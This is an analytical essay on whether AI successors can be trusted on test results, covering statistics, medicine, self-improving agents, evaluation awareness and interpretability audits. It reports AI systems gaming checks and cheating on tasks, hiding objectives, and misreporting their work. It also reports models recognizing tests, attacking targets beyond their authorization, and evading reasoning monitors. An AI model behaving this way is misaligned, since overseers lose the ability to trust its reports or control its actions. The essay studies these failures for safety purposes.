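| Limit on the failure rate | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Even a good system may not pass. A system with a true failure rate of one in two million has only about a 22% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. To have a 75% chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in ten million.

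Medical researchers have used this calculation for decades. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) applies it to cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, a researcher can be 90% confident that the true rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. But Carter and Woolson warn against inferring from so few patients that a treatment is harmless.

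The 3/n rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before reporting none. If testers notice only half of a system's failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. Repeated tests also provide weaker evidence than different ones, as repeated games do in a gating match. If a developer runs 40 different tests ten times each and the system does the same thing in every repeat, the limit is about 7%, instead of the 0.75% that 400 different tests would give.

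*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, does the same kind of calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

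Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring the death rate to within about 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for their 100 cars. A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion of the report, asked why anyone would use only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, it would take 14 years. But putting 100,000 cars on public roads is no longer a test before release, and the other people on those roads bear the risk. The objection is stronger for AI systems that answer questions, since three million automated trials may be feasible.

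More trials also don't help if the system changes in the meantime. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the calculation assumes the same system and the same pattern of use throughout. A developer who replaces a system every few months can't simply add the old version's clean record to the new one's.

Strigini defends the report's conclusion when the only evidence of safety is distance driven without an accident. Other evidence can reduce the number of trials needed. Structural engineers understand loads and materials well enough to calculate what a new bridge will bear, so they don't have to build thousands of bridges and count how many collapse. Nobody has a comparable theory for large neural networks, so their developers have to rely more on testing, even for failures too rare to test for.

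### Medicine that works before anyone understands it

The best case for trusting results comes from medicine. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors often have better evidence that a treatment works than for any theory of why it works. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century and are still uncertain why it works.

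London adds that convincing explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removed as much breast tissue as possible, because they thought it would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually proved them wrong. Researchers also expected large doses of vitamins to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped one trial early because people taking beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were getting more cancer and dying more often than those who weren't.

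These cases are a serious problem for anyone who would accept a successor because its developers can plausibly explain why it is safe. *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarizes London's conclusion that accuracy should take priority when it conflicts with interpretability. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because a less accurate model can miss diseases that a more accurate one would catch.

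*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) calls the comparison with drugs misguided because different medical tools require different levels of understanding. For example, only specialists can operate radiography machines. This is true, but it doesn't show that AI systems are among the tools people must understand. A better objection is that a drug has no aims, and can't recognize a clinical trial or look for new ways to achieve something. A drug's side effects also usually harm patients one at a time, and a regulator can withdraw it, while many copies of one AI system could make the same mistake on the same day.

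Drug regulators don't take a clean trial as proof of safety either. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they require companies to use the 3/n rule for side effects that never appeared in the trials. Some side effects appear only after a drug is on the market. Doctors can accept that risk when the harm is limited and they have time to respond.

Geoffrey Hinton, a well-known neural network researcher who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, makes a different argument for trusting results. In 2018 he spoke out against requiring AI systems to explain their decisions. He has also pointed out that people are bad at explaining their own. On WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he says that when a word comes to mind halfway through a sentence, the writer has no idea why and can only make up a partly true story afterwards. In an older interview with Times Higher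 Education, he asked whether someone who owned a very good device but didn't know how it worked would immediately get rid of it.

We often trust people on their record. Patients choose surgeons with good results, and passengers don't ask pilots to explain how they judge a landing. *Data over dialogue* reports the argument that other people's minds, and even our own, are about as opaque as an AI system. But we know a great deal about other people before we look at their record. They need sleep and fear punishment, and most of them would be horrified to kill a stranger. When this isn't enough, we add other safeguards, as when a bank requires two employees to open a vault. We have much less background knowledge of this kind about an AI system.

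Hinton has become much more worried about AI systems' aims. Taylor (2023) reported his warning about a "nightmare scenario" in which chatbots begin to seek power. According to Zhao (2025), by the end of 2025 he thought the safest approach was to design future systems to care about people as a mother cares for her baby. This view is consistent with thinking that requiring explanations is pointless, but it means that good performance isn't enough for him either.

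### Rudin's case against black boxes

Rudin thinks people usually don't have to choose between accuracy and understanding. She compares COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, with a model that fits in three lines. The short model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

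Long questionnaires also fail in ways that a test on clean data would miss. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. In *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin describes Glenn Rodriguez, who was refused parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score.

Rudin doesn't think explaining a black box afterwards solves the problem. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and users can't tell when. An explanation can even match the model's predictions but give the wrong reason for them. For example, a model that uses age and criminal history might seem to use race, because all three are correlated in the data.

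Hinton and Rudin both distrust explanations that people construct after a decision, but Hinton would do without them, while Rudin would build models that don't need them. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends such explanations and argues that hospitals can deal with the ethical problems of black boxes without first solving the technical ones.

Rudin's argument is hard to apply to a successor AI system mainly because nobody has an equally good interpretable alternative. Her strongest examples use tables whose columns each mean something, such as age or number of arrests, but nobody has written a short list of rules that plays Go like KataGo. Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, so her rule would not exclude a system that has no such alternative.

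She might reply that researchers have given up too easily because they believe they have to sacrifice accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped her team find errors in the data and improve the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. She also says she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. But she was writing in 2018 about healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, so this is weak evidence about systems that write software or carry out long tasks.

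The pneumonia example shows most clearly where London and Rudin disagree. London says the network correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and doctors should use it only for that. Rudin would say doctors can't restrict a model sensibly if they don't know how it treats asthma. Both are partly right. Restricting the network to the decision researchers had tested would have protected the patients, but someone would first have had to notice that sending people home was a different decision.

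Checking a system's answers can sometimes replace understanding the system. Rudin told AIhub that black boxes are fine when mistakes don't matter much or when people can verify the output afterwards. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

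*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) adds that patients increasingly want reasons for their treatment, and that a black box arguably can't give any, since nobody can follow or evaluate its deliberations. Giving reasons matters for respecting patients, but a system could give excellent reasons and still be unsafe.

London's own proposal is stricter than the argument from games. He would allow an AI system only for specific tasks on which researchers have validated it, with trials against current practice and continued monitoring afterwards. A developer could follow this rule for a successor that reads X-rays, but much less easily for one that will work for hours without supervision on tasks its users haven't thought of yet.

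## What happens when a successor AI system is accepted on test results?

Some experimental AI coding agents already select their own successors by test score, without requiring a person to read the changes first. A coding agent combines a language model with software that lets the model read, write and run code. Because that software is also code, the agent can edit it to produce a modified version of itself.

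Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a program with a stricter rule. It may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful for its current goals. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes. For example, a new tool for running tests might help an agent in one setup and hinder it in another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a test.

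### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, stays the same throughout, so only the code around it changes. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
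2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children attempt another 140.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, where agents change existing Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has smaller tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features were ordinary engineering, such as replacing a single piece of text instead of a whole file, or making several attempts and picking the best.

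The Polyglot result also shows how picking the top scorer exaggerates progress. On the 50 tasks used during the search, the best agent scored 38.0%, over seven points more than on the full set. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks weren't unusually easy for it. The top scorer among dozens of agents has probably had some luck, or its features may suit those tasks. Still, most of the gain also appeared on the full set.

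The improvements also helped in other settings. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the best one 59.5%. The agent that developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent that developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent, a gain small enough that it could easily be luck if the test had 200 tasks.

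### A looser rule than a gating match

In AlphaGo Zero's gating match, a new network had to beat the current one by a fixed margin to replace it. The Darwin Gödel Machine adds a child to its archive if the child's code runs and it can still edit code, even if it doesn't beat its parent. The child's score only affects how often the system picks it as a parent later.

This let the system keep agents that a gate would have rejected. In rounds 4 and 56, a child scored lower than its parent, but its line later produced an agent that beat all its predecessors. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without an archive, which always modified the latest working agent. It did worse, because one bad change made all later improvements harder.

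A gating match also gets harder as the current network improves, while a coding benchmark stays the same, so agents can become increasingly well suited to the benchmark's particular tasks.

An agent could enter the archive without being approved for use. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments, never deployed them for real work, and reported no harmful behaviour. They also warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could make unwanted behaviour worse from one generation to the next.

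### When a good agent has poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that writes better code will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, using the Darwin Gödel Machine, a similar system called SICA, and their own Huxley-Gödel Machine. After each search finished, they compared the score that had guided the search, for every agent with descendants, with the best result among that agent's descendants.

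| System | Correlation with best descendant, SWE-bench | Correlation, Polyglot | Final agent, SWE-bench | Final agent, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 | 53.3% | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 | 56.7% | 30.5% |

Squaring the correlation of 0.285 gives about 0.08, so an agent's own SWE-bench score accounted for only about 8% of the variation in how good its best descendant was.

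The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates an agent by the record of its whole family:

family score = tasks solved by the agent and all its descendants / tasks they attempted.

In an invented example, agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 24 and 21. Agent B solves only 24, but its children solve 33 and 36. A's family score is 75/180 (about 42%) and B's is 93/180 (about 52%). The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to pick A as the next parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to pick B.

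The family score has an advantage in predicting descendants' results because it includes some of them. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant when they calculated the correlation. They also gave more weight to agents with more test results. Without this weighting, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.512, not far above SICA's 0.444. Noise may also explain part of the other systems' weak correlation, since a score from a few dozen tasks measures ability only roughly.

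The differences between the final agents are small too. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, a score of 56.7% means 34 solved and 53.3% means 32. The saving in computing is more convincing, at 517 processor-hours instead of 1,231, although part of it came from running tests and modifications in parallel. The study gives good reason to doubt that the best current agent is the best one to build on, but it doesn't measure precisely how often the two differ.

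Wang, Piękos and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a system given an exact measure of how good each agent's descendants would become could act like Schmidhuber's machine. One assumption is that only the final agent's test performance matters. Even a perfect version would therefore ensure a high test score, but it would ensure safety only if the tests fully measured safety.

### Successors in 2026

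*Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents edit both the code they use for tasks and the procedure that proposes changes. It therefore relies less on the assumption that an agent good at coding is also good at improving itself. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) uses "comparative evolution", a term from its title.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the fifth-best agent from a system that develops agents in groups scored 58.3%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 56.7%. These scores are consistent with a test of 60 tasks, in which case the two agents differ by one task.

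The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. Pre-release test results are harder to interpret for such an agent, because by the time it finishes a user's task it may differ from the version that passed the test.

### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and that all the tests had passed, when it had run nothing. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it prevented this.

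One agent scored 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it got around the check without solving the problem. A rule that accepts the highest score would have chosen the second agent. That agent's code change was short enough to print in the paper, so a programmer who read it could see what was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and report that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code. Hiding it evidently didn't stop the gaming completely.

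### Eleven hours or 270

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, ran into a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

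METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
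| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The way testers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three properly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers leave those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same ten attempts would therefore give a time horizon below 20 hours, about 20 hours or above 20 hours.

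METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is sensible for someone who wants work done within the rules. But this can underestimate ability, since the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks properly. Counting cheating as success gives credit for finding a loophole, which may be much easier than the task, and the resulting 270 hours is far longer than any task in the test. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes the data from several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

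METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others. The rate of cheating may also depend on how testers word the instructions, not only on the model.

Programs rarely win games through quirks in the scoring, although the first program trained to beat KataGo did. A large set of coding tasks has room for many more such quirks, and testers may not know about one until a model exploits it.

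### Recognizing a test

A test score is also less informative if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in use. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. A single run can't show that training usually has this effect, but OpenAI also reported that a much newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026.

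Researchers often measure evaluation awareness from a model's written reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, counts remarks such as "this might be a test", even when the model is unsure. This method misses cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down. The measured rate could also rise because the model writes about its suspicions more often, even if it is no better at recognizing tests.

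*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach, using records of both tests and real use to measure how reliably a model can tell the two apart and how easily models recognize each benchmark as a test. It also calibrates the measurement for each model. Some such correction is necessary because a model that called everything a test would recognize every test without being able to tell tests from real use.

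Their second measurement could help developers choose tests that are harder to recognize. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another approach, forecasting misbehaviour by simulating the work that the company's staff give to Codex, its coding system. Tests that closely resemble real work should contain fewer clues that they are tests.

A chess program has nothing like evaluation awareness. AlphaZero chooses a move from the position on the board, and the same position can come up in a gating match, a tournament or someone's analysis at home, so the program can't tell whether the game counts. Even if it could, the best move would be the same. A language model, by contrast, reads instructions, files and messages, any of which can look artificial enough to suggest a test.

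### A successor that failed

The best evidence for behavioural tests is that they have stopped a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas.

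According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was also less prone to "laziness" when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk of unauthorized actions. A benchmark that only counted finished tasks might have favoured the model OpenAI rejected.

Shelving the model hurt OpenAI, which was about to hold its annual developer conference, so the tests clearly had some influence. The tests weren't the only pressure, though. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* describes recent security incidents, a lawsuit by Florida's attorney general and an upcoming Senate hearing. None of the three reports gives a failure rate, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short.

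A developer can learn much more from a failed safety test than from a passed one, even if the model often recognizes tests. In the earlier example, where a dangerous successor would pass 95% of the time, a pass barely lowered the 10% chance of danger. If a safe successor would fail once in a thousand times, a failure would raise the chance of danger from 10% to about 85%.

The result also depends on the choice of test. After OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But Mint reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks. Both results can be correct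 because the tests put the models in different situations. A developer who saw only OpenAI's result would have too favourable a view of the successor.

### What OpenAI released next

Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI would keep the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for further training. On 17 November, about seven weeks after deciding to shelve GPT-6.1, OpenAI announced two other models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

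The blogger thezvi's post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the safety results from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

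OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported its work inaccurately, then released models that were worse in one aspect of reporting than GPT-6 Astra. These decisions could be consistent, since GPT-6.1 may have been much worse and also had problems with authorization. thezvi argues that similar scores are a bad sign because tests become more misleading as models improve. That may be true, but similar scores alone can't show it.

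Retraining a model after it fails also weakens the evidence from a later pass. Suppose each new version still has a hidden problem and a 10% chance of passing the tests anyway. After five versions, the chance that at least one has passed is about 41%. Developers can reduce this risk by reserving some tests for the final version.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible faults partly reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious ones. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because training might have made the faults harder to detect instead of removing them. METR says testers can't tell which has happened from an ordinary evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

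## Does looking inside a successor say more about its safety than testing it?

If training can hide a model's faults from testers, the obvious alternative to more tests is interpretability, research that explains a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for it in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell you something but which nobody would rely on.

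Amodei hopes for the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI models, which would probably find tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other flaws. He said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan for even very advanced AI within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

### Finding an aim that somebody planted

One reason for his optimism was an experiment that Marks and colleagues published in 2025 as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a language model a hidden objective based on reward hacking (getting high scores in training in ways the trainers didn't intend) and trained it to conceal that objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Amodei adds that some of the successful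 teams made good use of interpretability tools.

Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate. The 95% confidence interval for three successes out of four is about 19% to 99%. It also isn't clear that the teams needed to look inside the model. Marks and colleagues introduced a technique that needs only the model's output, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. That message may contain information the model learned to hide when answering as an assistant.

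Comparing methods takes many audits, but people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into a model using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

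The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Auditor's extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
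| Choosing the first words of the model's reply | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

For the three best results, another AI model generated a varied set of prompts for the auditor. Without those prompts, the same tools did no better than chat alone. Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it generates text. Steering towards honesty made audits worse because the models often produced false confessions of faults, and the auditor wasted time on them.

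Other ways of looking inside did better, but only on some models. The five internal tools averaged 46.9% on the easiest group of models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools averaged about 3.5 to 4 percentage points lower than chat alone.

Internal evidence sometimes helped. In one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the auditor found this scepticism in one of 16 runs with chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret. Features about AI governance led the auditor to ask about policy. But it found the same scepticism in 15 of 16 runs when it had the model continue plain text. With another model, which cheated on programming tests, the auditor never worked out what the autoencoder's features about programming problems meant.

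These results may understate the value of interpretability, since a better auditor might have understood the programming features. A commenter on the forum where Nanda published his reply to Amodei also pointed out that companies work much harder than researchers to make a model seem friendly, so a real model's internals may reveal more than its answers. That is plausible, but in AuditBench the stronger concealment training made the internal tools less effective too. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who could only use a model's inputs and outputs failed to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

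Even the best result leaves a lot of doubt. In the earlier example, a successor had a 10% chance of having dangerous aims. If an audit found such aims 58% of the time and never raised a false alarm, a clean audit would lower that chance to about 4.5%. For the models that were hardest to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, a clean audit would lower the chance only to about 8%. Developers also can't use AuditBench to measure how common false alarms are on clean models, because all its models have a planted behaviour.

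*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer method that slightly retrains the model on a small, fixed set of examples, instead of just prompting it or reading its activations. This can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The researchers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

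### Amodei and Nanda

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) explains why he changed his mind. He agrees that a sufficiently capable AI could tell testers whatever they want to hear, but he thinks people who reject testing for this reason hold interpretability to a lower standard than testing.

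One problem is that networks store many ideas in overlapping patterns, which current tools separate imperfectly. Another is that failing to find deception doesn't prove it isn't there. In the discussion under *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only that part. Another reader replied that existing explanations cover more like 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model that they try to explain.

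Without a breakthrough, Nanda expects neither testing nor interpretability to be highly reliable against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. By highly reliable he means perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He would combine many imperfect checks and include interpretability because it may catch problems the others miss.

Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to. Interpretability could detect most problems by 2027, as Anthropic hoped, and still be far from 99.9% reliable. Amodei also wanted to use scans together with other methods, and Nanda edited his post after realizing that Amodei hadn't called interpretability the only reliable way to detect deception. They still disagree about how good the scans can get. AuditBench's results support Nanda's view so far, but one benchmark from early 2026 can't show how good scans will be by 2030 or 2035.

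Nanda's team acted on his view in December 2025, when it announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering and linear probes, and inventing new ones only if those fail. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". Amodei's company has pledged to let independent evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. This adds another check, but it doesn't mean Amodei has stopped trusting scans.

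### Steering a model during a test

Looking inside a model can also change how testers interpret a test result. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in its Claude Sonnet model, and reports that simple steering worked better there than more complicated methods.

Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 1% of test scenarios (the figures here are invented). Testers can't tell whether it behaves well because it has good aims or because it recognizes the test. They can compare its activations on prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like real use, then subtract the difference while the model repeats the test. If it now breaks its instructions 6% of the time, some of its good behaviour probably depended on recognizing the test, and the first result was too favourable. If the rate stays at 1%, recognition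 probably mattered less, although the subtraction may have failed to suppress it.

Steering can also damage a model, as the false confessions in AuditBench show. Testers should therefore repeat the experiment with an unrelated vector of the same size. If that vector also raises the rate to 6%, testers can learn little about evaluation awareness from the increase.

### Nobody keeps score of a model's aims

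The steering vectors in AuditBench come from contrasts, such as the difference between a model's activations on honest and dishonest replies. Schut and colleagues extracted AlphaZero's concepts similarly, by comparing good lines of play with worse ones. Researchers also use linear probes on chess networks and language models. The methods carry over fairly well from chess to language models, but the results are much harder to check in language models.

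Researchers who think they have found a chess concept can look for it in new positions, use a strong engine to check whether the move it suggests works, and play the game out. When they think a direction in a language model represents wanting to please its users, they have no equivalent of the engine to check against. They can see whether the model flatters people, but they looked inside it because they didn't trust its behaviour.

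Planting an aim in a model avoids this problem because the researchers know in advance what the aim is. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, fairly readable part of it, whereas an aim that developed over months of ordinary training could be spread more widely through the model.

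Finding an idea inside a model also doesn't show that the model will act on it, as with Leela's forgotten chess puzzles. A language model could similarly represent the limits of its task and still exceed them.

Auditors can miss ideas that people don't understand, much as the teachability step in the AlphaZero study could have removed concepts that grandmasters can't learn. The sparse autoencoder tool's raw output was too long and noisy for the auditor to use, so Sheshadri and colleagues filtered it. They had a language model judge whether the features at each point in a text shared a theme, and discarded the points without one as probable noise. But if a model had an aim with no familiar human description, the evidence might well have been in the discarded points.

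*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool with a related limit. The tool measures how activations affect the model's later words, averaged over many contexts, to identify ideas that the model is "poised to verbalize" (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). This could help an auditor notice an idea that a model has but doesn't mention. But most of a model's processing lies outside this set of ideas, so finding nothing suspicious there doesn't show that the rest is safe.

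### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading this is much easier than interpreting activations, but it may not match what the network computed. Nanda thinks the chain of thought is more informative on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, because the model probably has to write down intermediate steps to solve them.

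The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how a model's written reasoning can change the meaning of a test result. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that, in simulations, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning often acknowledged the limits of the task before it went beyond them. This is more worrying than a misunderstanding of what it was allowed to do, which its actions alone could have suggested. Astra went beyond its task much less often when the instructions said that anything not listed was off limits.

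A model's reasoning is good evidence only if the model doesn't adjust it for the people reading it. OpenAI tests whether a model can adjust its reasoning by giving it instructions about that reasoning, such as to work through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI found this low rate encouraging, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

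By September, the rate on shorter reasoning (750 to 1,250 tokens, which are words or parts of words) was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Models are less able to control longer reasoning, so the 60.9% isn't comparable with the 0.3% from March. But the increase across the three newer figures is still very large.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. When told to avoid detection in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI still considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

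Both claims can be true, but the number of flags depends on how much the monitor can see. In a hypothetical case where a monitor catches 80 of one model's 100 bad actions and only 40 of the next model's 100, flags fall by half although the behaviour is the same. Astra also did better in OpenAI's test of whether models go beyond an authorized target, which testers can score from actions alone, so harder-to-read reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

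Part of the concern is a recent change in how OpenAI designs its models. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that the change lets models think longer before writing each token of their reasoning. This could leave less for a monitor to read. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Other factors may also have reduced Astra's monitorability.

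### Building a safety case

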